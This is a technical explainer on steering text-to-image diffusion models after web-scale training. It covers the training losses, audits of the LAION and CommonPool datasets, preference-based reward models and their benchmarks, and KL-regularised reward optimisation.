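# Steering image generators toward human-preferred and ethical outputs after training on web data

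## Why a generator trained on web images and captions is hard to control

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Imagen, is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on up to several billion images from public web pages, each paired with whatever text the page attached to it. The result, called the base model, can draw an enormous range of things, but it also reproduces problems in the web data, including odd framing, descriptions that only partly match the picture, pornography and stereotypes. Since about 2023, researchers have added a second stage that trains the model further using judgements of images made by people or other networks. Each judgement is represented by a number called a reward. What the second stage has to correct depends on how the first one works, including the formula that training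 minimises.

### How the models learn and draw

Most current image generators are diffusion models or close relatives. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that later systems build on. One step of training goes like this:

1. Take an image $x_0$ from the training set, together with its caption $c$.
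2. Pick a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (the 2020 experiments used $T = 1000$), and draw an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian random numbers the size of the image.
3. Blend the two: $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The fixed schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so a low $t$ leaves the image nearly intact and $t = T$ leaves practically nothing but noise.
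4. Give the network $x_t$, $t$ and $c$, have it predict the noise, and adjust its weights to shrink the squared error.

Over the whole dataset, training therefore minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2 .$$

The 2020 models had no captions. Text-to-image models feed the caption in as one more input and leave the rest alone.

To separate noise from picture, the network has to learn what pictures look like. Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate* that a noise prediction is also a guess at the clean image, $x_0$, because one can solve the blending equation for it. The guess concerns the broad layout at high noise levels and the fine detail at low ones.

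Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and applies the network again and again:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z .$$

Each pass subtracts some of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every pass except the last then adds a small amount of fresh noise, $\sigma_t z$. The number $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the signal's variance that step $t$ of the noising preserves, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these fractions up to step $t$. DDIM, a later sampler, adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the image. Stable Diffusion and many later models run these steps on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

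A flow-matching model learns a velocity instead of a noise estimate. In the simplest version, which Chen sets out, one draws noise $z$ and a training image $y$, joins them by the straight line $x_t = (1-t)z + ty$, and trains the network on

$$L_{\text{FM}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (y - z)\big\|^2 ,$$

here with the caption added. Many such lines cross the same point, so the network learns their average direction. Sampling starts at noise and takes small steps along the predicted velocity. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, built Stable Diffusion 3 this way and found that image quality suffered less than with other formulations when they cut the number of steps. They count time in the opposite direction, with $t = 1$ as noise, and a reader who moves between papers has to check the convention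 each time. For the question of control the choice between diffusion and flow matching changes little. Both losses are squared errors on noised copies of training images.

Developers rarely sample from the plain model. They use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates, at each step, the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network for both predictions by replacing the condition with an empty token in a random share of the training steps. At sampling time they combine the two:

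$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) .$$

With $w = 0$ this is the ordinary model. A larger $w$ moves the image toward whatever distinguishes pictures with this caption from pictures in general. This improves individual samples but makes them more alike, a trade-off that Ho and Salimans measured on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the technique, according to *Generative Models* (2026). That text writes the strength as $\lambda$, which corresponds to $1 + w$. At $\lambda = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and above 1 the sampler moves away from the unprompted prediction.

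One more tool recurs in nearly all the later training. Updating every weight of a large network takes a great deal of memory, and *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper way, originally for language models. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices beside them. A layer that computed $h = Wx$ now computes

$$h = Wx + BAx ,$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix, $B$ is $m \times k$, $A$ is $k \times m$, and $k$ is far smaller than $m$. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, applied this to Stable Diffusion and had about 800,000 numbers to train instead of 800 million. The product $BA$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model, and because $W$ never changes, dropping $BA$ gives the base model back.

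### Captions that nobody checked

The caption $c$ in these formulas may not describe its image accurately, because nobody checked it. Training on unchecked labels is called weak supervision. The labels here are alt text, the descriptions in a web page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors and that browsers show when an image fails to load. Many site owners write alt text for search engines, which also read it.

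The best-documented collection of web images and captions is LAION-5B, which Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) assembled for the open research group LAION. They began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out every image that had alt text. They downloaded these images and discarded any pair whose text was shorter than five characters or whose image was smaller than 5 kilobytes. They then applied a filter based on CLIP, which shaped the collection more than any other step.

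CLIP is a network from OpenAI that converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. It was trained to give matching images and texts similar vectors and mismatched ones dissimilar vectors, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors serves as a measure of how well a text fits an image. Schuhmann and colleagues removed English image-text pairs with a cosine below 0.28 and all other pairs with a cosine below 0.26. This discarded about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text. Stability AI, one of LAION's funders, is the company behind Stable Diffusion, which was trained on subsets of the collection.

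The filter tests only whether CLIP places the image and the text near each other, not whether the caption is complete or the picture is well made, lawful or decent. When Schuhmann and colleagues searched their own collection for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset, the first result, which had passed the filter, was captioned "sun snow dog". A model trained on that pair gets three nouns and has to learn without the caption's help that the dog is rolling or that the light matters. Some captions are worse, and the curators acknowledge that the alt text includes search-engine spam and incoherent lists of keywords.

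In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited a CLIP filter on CommonPool, a newer set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, inferring people's attributes from the text and images. The filter dropped material relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates than other material, and it favoured Western countries. Some groups that were scarce in the raw data became scarcer. Material from stock-photo sites and American and British news sites passed at well above the average rate, and many images from sexually explicit sites remained after both the pornography filter and the CLIP filter. Part of the reason is that the curators chose their cutoffs to do well on measures such as image-classification accuracy. Hong and colleagues conclude that "quality" here encodes somebody's norms, and their results support this, although an audit of the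 filter alone cannot show how much of the skew ends up in a finished generator.

### What the audits found

LAION published its data openly, so outsiders could inspect it, which the owners of private collections do not allow. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, the smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, and found images and texts depicting rape, along with pornography, malign stereotypes, and racist and ethnic slurs. The curators responded with better labels for LAION-5B. Their detectors marked 3% of the images, about 175 million, as sexual or otherwise unsuitable. The curators tagged these images but kept them in so that each user could decide whether to use them. They also tried to filter out illegal content, warned that their detectors were imperfect, and advised against using the data in deployed products without careful study.

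The collection's main English part also contains about 700 million duplicate pairs, nearly 30% of that part, according to earlier work cited in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023). A picture that occurs many times counts many times in the loss, so a model can end up reproducing it almost exactly.

In December 2023 the researcher David Thiel reported thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a new version without the links to the known abuse material. LAION distributes links and captions, not the pictures, so correcting the list does not delete copies that people had already downloaded or change models already trained on them.

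CommonPool was meant to be a more careful successor to LAION-5B, and its curators added filters for sexual and toxic content and a tool for blurring faces. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) still found credit card and passport numbers in it. The paper estimates that at least 136,000 images in the dataset show people's résumés and that the blurring tool misses at least 100 million real faces. Anyone who downloads the data can also turn the blurring off. CommonPool and LAION-5B overlap substantially because both draw on Common Crawl, so they are not independent samples of the web. The findings still show that a second, more carefully filtered scrape did not solve the problem.

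### What the loss leaves out

Suppose, though, that someone removed everything illegal, private and hateful. The training loss would still have no term for what a user wants.

Squared error is lowest when the prediction is the mean, so the best noise prediction for a noisy image and a caption is the average of all the noises that could have produced that image, weighted by how likely each one is under the training data. A network that predicted this average correctly at every noise level, and was sampled in fine enough steps, would generate images for a caption in the same proportions as they appear in the training set. The loss measures only how well the model matches those proportions. If one in ten training pictures captioned "a dog" cuts the dog off at the edge of the frame, the loss is lowest for a model that does the same in one sample out of ten, and a model that always centred the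 dog would have a higher loss.

Web photographs often show objects from strange camera positions, half visible or cut off at the border, while users usually prefer a standard viewpoint and a well-centred subject. Prabhudesai and colleagues use this kind of mismatch to motivate AlignProp, a method that trains directly on a reward. Captions are also noisy, and where text and picture disagree in the data, the model learns the disagreement. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) attributes several faults to training for likelihood on broad web data. Models get the number or colour of objects wrong, repeat stereotypes, and produce some images that are blurred or full of artefacts. They can also produce explicit or violent pictures, sometimes without any request for them.

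An old result shows that better likelihood can come with much worse pictures. Ho and colleagues compared two losses on small photographs, the proper bound on the likelihood of the data and the simplified squared error above, which gives less weight to the lowest noise levels. The proper bound gave slightly better likelihood, 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75 (lower is better). But the simplified loss gave far better pictures, with a Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, of 3.17 against 13.51. They also found that most of the information a model needs to encode an image exactly describes details no viewer can perceive. Training for likelihood therefore mostly improves those details, while a sixth finger or a missing second cat changes the number of bits very little.

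The loss is still a useful guide. Esser and colleagues trained models of increasing size and found that lower loss on held-out images correlated strongly with better prompt-following and higher human ratings. While a model still falls short of matching its data, matching it more closely improves the model. But a larger network trained for longer also reproduces the data's flaws more accurately.

The second omission follows from step 1 of the recipe, in which training always starts from real images. The model never produces a finished image during training, so nothing penalises the mistakes it makes when generating images from scratch. The heavy use of guidance suggests that unguided samples fall short of what users want. But guidance can only strengthen the association between prompt and image that the model learned from the data. If the web associates a caption with a stereotype, we should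 expect increasing $w$ to strengthen the stereotype.

### What better data can and cannot repair

Developers clean their training data, which helps. Before training at full scale, Esser and colleagues used automatic detectors to remove sexually explicit images, dropped images that a rating system scored as unattractive, and removed near-duplicates to keep the model from reproducing training images. LAION had earlier offered a subset of images chosen for attractiveness by its aesthetics predictor.

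Captions that come with web images tend to name the main subject and omit the background, the composition and any visible writing. Esser and colleagues therefore also used CogVLM, a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text), to write new captions for the training images. They kept the original caption in half of the cases because the generator might otherwise forget things that CogVLM can't describe. To test the effect of the new captions, they trained two otherwise identical models for 250,000 steps, one on original captions only and one on the mixture. They compared the models on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position.

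| GenEval task | Original captions (% correct) | Half machine-written (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.00 | 93.75 |
| Two objects | 41.41 | 52.53 |
| Counting | 33.44 | 41.56 |
| Colours | 71.54 | 68.09 |
| Position | 6.50 | 18.00 |
| Matching colours to objects | 11.75 | 24.75 |
| Overall | 43.27 | 49.78 |

Machine-written captions help most where web captions are poorest. People rarely write in alt text that a cup stands to the left of a plate, and training on machine-written captions nearly tripled the success rate for position, though only to 18%. Two of the easier tasks got slightly worse. These were small models, and larger ones did better. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.68 out of 1 overall and 0.40 on position. Stability AI then trained it on human preferences, which added to the gains from filtering, recaptioning and scale, but not on every task.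 At the same resolution, the overall score rose to 0.71 and counting rose from 0.66 to 0.73, while position fell to 0.34.

Stricter filtering isn't enough, because a filter removes only what its detector recognizes, and the audits show that detectors miss some material. Each filter also shifts the proportions of what remains, as the CLIP filter did with older women and with non-Western countries, and the model then learns the new proportions. The main limitation is that a filter only decides whether a picture stays in the collection, so it can't capture which of two possible pictures for a prompt people would prefer. A developer could instead train on a small set of ideal examples chosen by hand, but Prabhudesai and colleagues object that pictures with the desired properties are hard to collect and that selecting them easily introduces new biases. People find it easier to compare existing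 pictures, so most of the work gathers rankings.

The idea of training on such judgements came from language models, which developers first train to predict text and then fine-tune on human feedback about their answers. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) treats this two-stage process as the roadmap for image generators.

Researchers have tried to steer image generators toward four goals. Aesthetics means that people find the picture attractive and free of visible defects. Fidelity to the prompt means that the picture contains what the user asked for, in the right number, colour and place. Safety means that the model does not produce sexual, violent or otherwise harmful images, even if the prompt invites them, so a safe model must sometimes depart from the prompt. Fair depiction concerns how the model shows people when the prompt doesn't specify their sex, age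 or skin colour. It is the hardest goal to write down as a reward, because balance is a matter of proportions across many portraits of doctors, for example, and can't be judged from a single one.

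## Turning a goal into a score

Training a model toward any of these goals requires a function $r(x,c)$ that takes an image $x$, and usually its prompt $c$, and returns one number. Training then changes the model so that its images get higher numbers. This may damage anything the function doesn't measure, so a developer needs to know what information goes into the score and whose judgements, if anyone's, it is based on.

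### What the available scores measure

LAION's aesthetics predictor is a small network that uses an image's CLIP vector to rate how attractive the image is. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) report in *Human Preference Score v2* that the predictor is based on two collections of human ratings, one of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attractive picture of a castle gets the same score whether the user asked for a castle or a bicycle.

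CLIP similarity, the cosine that LAION used to filter its web pairs, depends on the prompt, but CLIP compresses a whole sentence into one vector and loses much of the word order. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, point out that it can confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". They tested it on Winoground, a benchmark in which each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A score passes an item only if it matches both images and both captions correctly. CLIP passes 7.8% of items, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

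Preference models start from a network such as CLIP and continue its training on people's choices between images for the same prompt. The best-known models date from 2023. PickScore, introduced in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), and HPS v2 (Wu and colleagues, 2023) keep CLIP's design. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a related network called BLIP and lets the image and text features interact before computing a score. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) switched to a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters.

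A preference model combines attractiveness, realism and fidelity to the prompt into one number, so a more attractive or realistic image can outscore a more faithful one. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that the image PickScore ranked highest was often prettier than the one CLIP ranked highest, and at times less faithful to the prompt. On Winoground, all three 2023 models scored below random guessing (12.8% for ImageReward, 6.8% for PickScore and 4.0% for HPS v2), so training on several hundred thousand human choices had not taught them to distinguish who is doing what to whom.

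Lin and colleagues get much further by asking a question. Their VQAScore gives a vision-language model the image and a fixed template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", with the prompt in place of the braces. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(x,c) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, q(c)) ,$$

where $q(c)$ is the filled-in question. Off-the-shelf models passed between 28% and 30% of Winoground items this way, and a model that Lin and colleagues trained for the purpose passed 46%. They use the probability because the answers themselves are biased. One popular model said "Yes" to 80% of a set of questions whose right answer was "No". Higher VQAScores also go with better images in practice: *GenAI-Bench* (2024) found that people gave clearly higher ratings for fidelity when the score picked the best of nine candidates. By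 its makers' own account, VQAScore does not evaluate beauty, toxicity or bias.

For simple prompts a program can check the picture directly. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, wrote such a checker for the GenEval benchmark, whose 553 prompts come from templates such as "a photo of a [COLOR] [OBJECT]". It works as follows:

1. An object detector looks for 80 kinds of everyday object and outlines each one it finds. The checker keeps detections with a confidence above 0.3. For counting prompts it requires 0.9, because the detector otherwise reports too many copies of the same thing.
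2. If the prompt asks for a number (2, 3 or 4), the count of detections has to equal it.
3. If the prompt asks for a position, such as "to the left of", the checker compares the centres of the two objects' boxes. They must lie a minimum distance apart, in proportion to the size of the boxes.
4. If the prompt asks for a colour, the checker crops the object, paints its background grey and has CLIP choose among 11 colour names.

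An image scores 1 if every requested element is right and 0 otherwise. On 1,200 images, this score agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The checker makes mistakes on objects with holes, overlapping objects of the same kind and clip art, and the 83% figure applies to generators from 2023. When the rule is used as a reward, anyone can see why an image failed. But it ignores how good the image looks and gives no partial credit. If the prompt asks for three dogs, an ugly picture of three dogs scores 1, while a picture of four dogs scores 0, the same as a picture of an empty field.

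The most flexible scorer is a vision-language model acting as a judge, because it can be instructed to assess anything. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to get a score from one. The judge can write a rating as text, or the score can be the probability of a word such as "good" ("Yes" in VQAScore). The paper's own method, LLaVA-Reward, scores images with a small output layer trained on the model's internal state, without generating text. The paper compares many scores on MJ-Bench, a set of image pairs in which the better image is known. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each score ranked the better image higher, excluding ties.

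| Score | Fidelity to prompt | Safety | Freedom from artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 59.5 | 33.3 | 68.4 |
| LAION aesthetics | 52.7 | 53.6 | 92.5 |
| ImageReward | 64.7 | 38.7 | 81.8 |
| PickScore | 64.6 | 42.2 | 89.6 |
| HPS v2.1 | 70.1 | 41.3 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-Reward (8.2 billion parameters) | 67.5 | 93.6 | 94.3 |

In the safety column, CLIP and the three preference models ranked the unsafe image higher more often than not, perhaps because a picture that carries out an unsafe request also fits its prompt better. Training a generator on their scores could therefore make it less safe. GPT-4o's safety accuracy drops from 100% to 35.3% if ties count as errors, because it gave both images the same rating in roughly two pairs out of three. A tied pair provides no training signal about which image to favour. LLaVA-Reward, whose scores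 are continuous, had far fewer ties, and its accuracy with ties counted as errors was 59.2%.

### Whose preferences

The preference models differ mainly in the human choices they were trained on. The people choosing ranged from hobbyists to paid contractors, and they did not all answer the same question.

| Dataset | Who judged | Judgements | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | Users of the chat service Discord | about 25,000 | Choose the best image of a group |
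| ImageReward | Trained annotators, recruited with an annotation company | 136,892 pairs | Rate each image from 1 to 7, then rank 4 to 9 images for one prompt |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a free web app, on their own prompts | 583,747 in the first training set | Select the preferred image of two, or declare a tie |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 | Rank a group of images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" |
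| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 1.17 million | Select the preferred image of two, considering beauty, fit to the prompt and coherence |

Pick-a-Pic has since grown to 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts in its second version, according to *FestDPO* (2026). Most work models the average preference of all users. But because the dataset also records which user made each choice, *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) could fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most choices.

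The written instructions for annotators determine which image counts as "preferred" when one is more attractive and the other is more faithful to the prompt. ImageReward gave its annotators a guiding question for hard cases: "Which generated images would you prefer to receive from AI painters?" Its instructions rank realism and harmlessness above fidelity to the prompt in most cases. HPD v2 goes further and tells annotators to choose a clearly better-looking image even if the other matches the prompt better. If the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, for example, an image with elf ears instead of horns should beat one that is blurred and misshapen. Pick-a-Pic has no such rules and leaves the trade-off to the user who wrote the prompt.

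These differences show up in test results. Ma and colleagues report that the LAION aesthetics predictor, which ignores the prompt, agrees with the human choice 76.8% of the time on HPD v2's test set. On Pick-a-Pic it does no better than chance, which is 56.8% there because the scoring rule gives half a point for some ties. Part of the gap probably comes from the images, since HPD v2 compares strong generators with weak ones and the uglier picture is often easy to spot. Even so, a developer who trains on HPS v2 adopts its guidance on horned cats, perhaps without knowing it.

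People also disagree with one another. On average, two ImageReward annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. In HPD v2, agreement was 93.1% when one image came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from the weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Labels therefore become noisier as the images become more alike, and in reward training all the images come from a single model. Ma and colleagues responded by collecting many votes per pair and training only on pairs where the votes gave more than 95% confidence. This removes noise, but also the pairs on which tastes differ.

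PickScore predicted the user's choice in 70.5% of test cases, compared with 68.0% for human experts, and Kirstain and colleagues call this accuracy superhuman. The experts were friends and colleagues of the research team who didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. The result shows how much a prompt leaves out, but it is weak evidence that PickScore judges pictures better than people do.

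### From judgements to a training loss

A comparison says which image won, and training needs a number for each image. The usual bridge is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every image a score $r$, and suppose that each image wins in proportion to $e^{r}$. Then the probability that a person prefers image A to image B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B) ,$$

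where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring image, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

To fit a network to a set of choices, one maximises the probability that the model assigns to all of them together. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns it into a loss:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big) ,$$

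with $x_w$ the winner and $x_l$ the loser for prompt $c$. If a share $p$ of people prefers A, this loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals $p$, that is, when the gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If everyone prefers A, there is no best gap, and the loss keeps falling as the two scores move apart. A preference network can also memorise its training pairs. Xu, Liu and colleagues saw ImageReward overfit quickly and had to freeze part of the network.

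Some methods account for people being unsure which image they prefer. Kirstain and colleagues treat a tie as half a win for each image. In HPSv3, the network outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score, and the loss averages the predicted preference over both spreads. This raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8%, but on HPDv3's test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

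The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every image of a horse wouldn't change the loss. A score of 2 for a horse and 1 for a kitchen therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the horse is the better picture.

PickScore multiplies the product of its two vectors by a learned constant, and a gap of 1 corresponds to 73% only after that multiplication. Published values for the same model are around 0.22 in some papers and around 22 in others, most likely because some papers leave out the constant. Someone who copies a training setting from one paper and the scoring code from another can be off by a factor of 100.

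The alternative is to have people rate single images, say from 1 to 5, and fit the network to the rating $y$:

$$L_{\text{point}} = \sum \big(r(x,c) - y\big)^2 .$$

Minimizing squared error also maximizes a likelihood. If each rating equals the true score plus Gaussian noise of fixed size, the negative log-probability of the ratings is the squared error, up to constants. The best prediction is the average rating people would give the image. Scores from different prompts are now comparable if raters use the scale the same way throughout.

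*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) obtains such a score by having a vision-language model output a digit from 1 to 5, then averaging the five digits weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model puts 10% on 3, 60% on 4 and 30% on 5, the reward is $0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2$. The reward is therefore continuous even though the model outputs only whole numbers, and ties are rare.

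### Comparisons or ratings

The same report from Alibaba's Qwen team compares the two losses in practice. The team collected two sets of human labels on attractiveness and visual texture, using images from the same pool of generators. For one set, annotators rated each image on a five-point scale for quality (clarity, lighting, colour, texture) and for fidelity (correct structure and no AI artefacts). For the other, they chose between two images for the same prompt. The team trained two reward models of the same architecture, one on each set, and then trained the generator on each reward.

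The generator that learned from ratings made better images than the one that learned from comparisons, with finer texture and fewer artefacts. Xu, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in ratings. A rating records how good an image is on a fixed scale, while a comparison records only which of two images is better, so two excellent images can produce the same comparison as two terrible ones. Because of this result, the team used ratings for all its vision-language rewards.

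The report gives little evidence for this decision. It shows sample images for three prompts, a hillside, a lighthouse and a doctor, but no win rates or scores. The two labelling schemes also differed in their criteria as well as their format. Annotators who compared images followed a strict order of priorities: fidelity to the prompt, then distortions, then texture, then beauty. Those who gave ratings scored quality and structure directly. The team argues that good generators usually satisfy the first two priorities, so texture and beauty decide the comparison. That may be true, but fidelity to the prompt must still have decided some comparisons, and those taught the pairwise model nothing about texture.

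The Qwen team's training subtracts the average reward of all the images made for the same prompt. This removes any fixed scale across prompts, so such a scale can't be what helped. The spacing between scores for images made for one prompt may have helped instead. If two images earn 4.8 and 2.1, the scores measure how much better the first one is, which a single vote does not.

Zhou and colleagues prefer the opposite approach. They argue that judges trained on a few discrete grades give biased scores and learn little from two images of nearly equal quality, because both get the same grade. They trained LLaVA-Reward on comparisons wherever they had pairs. For safety, where their data label single images as safe or unsafe, they used a yes-or-no classification loss. Neither group ran the other's design, so it is unclear which works better. A developer with an annotation budget could label one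 small set of images both ways and see which reward better predicts fresh judgements of the generator's own output.

### Testing a reward before training on it

A reward model's accuracy on human choices it has not seen can overstate how well it will work during training. A standard test set may pair images from different generators, and telling a strong generator from a weak one is easier than ranking images that one generator made for the same prompt, which the reward model has to do during training.

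Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) designed a benchmark for this situation, called TIA2, in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*. It has 550 prompts: 100 varied prompts from existing collections, 150 that ask for a number of objects ("three deer"), and 300 that ask for two different things ("a cat and a dog"). They generated 50 images for each prompt with Stable Diffusion 2.1, 27,500 in all. Three people labelled each image as a good or bad match to its prompt, and they could skip images. An image counted as good if at least two of them said so, and about 42% did.

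The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues computed it separately for each prompt and averaged the results, leaving out prompts whose 50 images all had the same label.

| Reward | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
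| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.683 | 0.565 | 0.613 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

Human preference data clearly help, but counting remains difficult. CLIP and BLIP-2, a similar image-text network, perform close to chance on it, and ImageReward isn't much better. The highest-scoring images matter most because training pushes the generator toward them. For the top five images per counting prompt, ImageReward's average precision was 0.611, slightly worse than CLIP's 0.622, so neither is a good training signal for improving counting.

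TextNorm is the remedy that Kim and colleagues propose. A reward model may give "two dogs" a high score for a picture of three dogs simply because there are dogs in it. TextNorm therefore also scores the picture against a set of false prompts, such as "three dogs" and "three cats", which a language model or a simple rule supplies. It then computes

$$r'(x,c_0) = \frac{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau}}{e^{r(x,c_0)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{r(x,c_j)/\tau}} ,$$

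where $c_0$ is the real prompt, the $c_j$ are the false ones, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates them. The result is high only if the real prompt fits distinctly better than its rivals. The version in the table averages ImageReward and PickScore after this step, in two of the three sets with a penalty where they disagree. Its lead is somewhat flattering, since Kim and colleagues lightly tuned its settings on the benchmark itself.

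The ranking was also tested by using the rewards for training. With a method that fine-tunes on the highest-scoring samples, TextNorm won about twice as many human comparisons for fidelity as it lost, at similar image quality. Reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, improved fidelity more but made the images worse. TIA2's annotators had looked mainly at fidelity, so a reward could score well on the benchmark and still neglect quality, which became apparent under reinforcement learning.

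Anyone can repeat this design with a different generator, and newer generators make it necessary because reward models become less reliable as images improve. The accuracies below, from Ma and colleagues, compare HPD v2, whose images come from generators up to Stable Diffusion 2.0, with HPDv3, which adds newer generators and good photographs.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HPD v2 (%) | Accuracy on HPDv3 (%) |
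|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 has an advantage on the second test because it learned from the same kind of data. The other three still fall by 14 to 18 percentage points, so they pick the image that people liked less in about four cases out of ten or slightly fewer.

An out-of-date reward can do harm by giving richer images lower scores. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to expand short prompts, then generated images from both versions with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The expanded prompts produced richer images, and the average score from the aesthetics predictor rose from 6.56 to 6.78. But CLIP similarity fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914, while PickScore and HPS v2 fell very slightly.

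Ba and colleagues explain the drop with a rough formula. Write $I(v)$ for the information in the image, $I(t)$ for that in the text, and $I(v;t)$ for what the two share. CLIP similarity then behaves like

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}} .$$

While a generator still misses parts of the prompt, improving it raises the numerator and therefore the score. Once the picture contains everything in the prompt, further detail such as light, background or texture increases only the denominator, $I(v)$, and lowers the score. Such a reward would help Stable Diffusion 1.5 but hold back a generator that already does what users ask.

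To see whether this matters in training, they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on several rewards and ran GenEval before and after. The untuned model scored 0.69. Tuning on PickScore lowered this to 0.66, mostly because of wrong colours, and tuning on raw CLIP similarity lowered it to 0.13. HPS v2 left the score at 0.69 and ImageReward raised it to 0.70, so not every older reward reduces fidelity, at least by this measure. Ba and colleagues' replacement reward assumes that the picture from the expanded prompt is always better, which users who want something plain may dispute. Still, the ten annotators in their study preferred the model tuned on this image-only reward in 70.9% of comparisons with the untuned model and 61.7% of comparisons with the PickScore version.

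### How far to follow the score

No reward is accurate enough to maximise without restraint. If training did nothing but raise $r$, the best possible generator would produce, for each prompt, only the single highest-scoring image, whatever it looked like. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output distribution away from that of the reference model, the frozen copy of the base model. For one prompt, the full objective is

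$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that the trained model generates image $x$, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the reference model generates it, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

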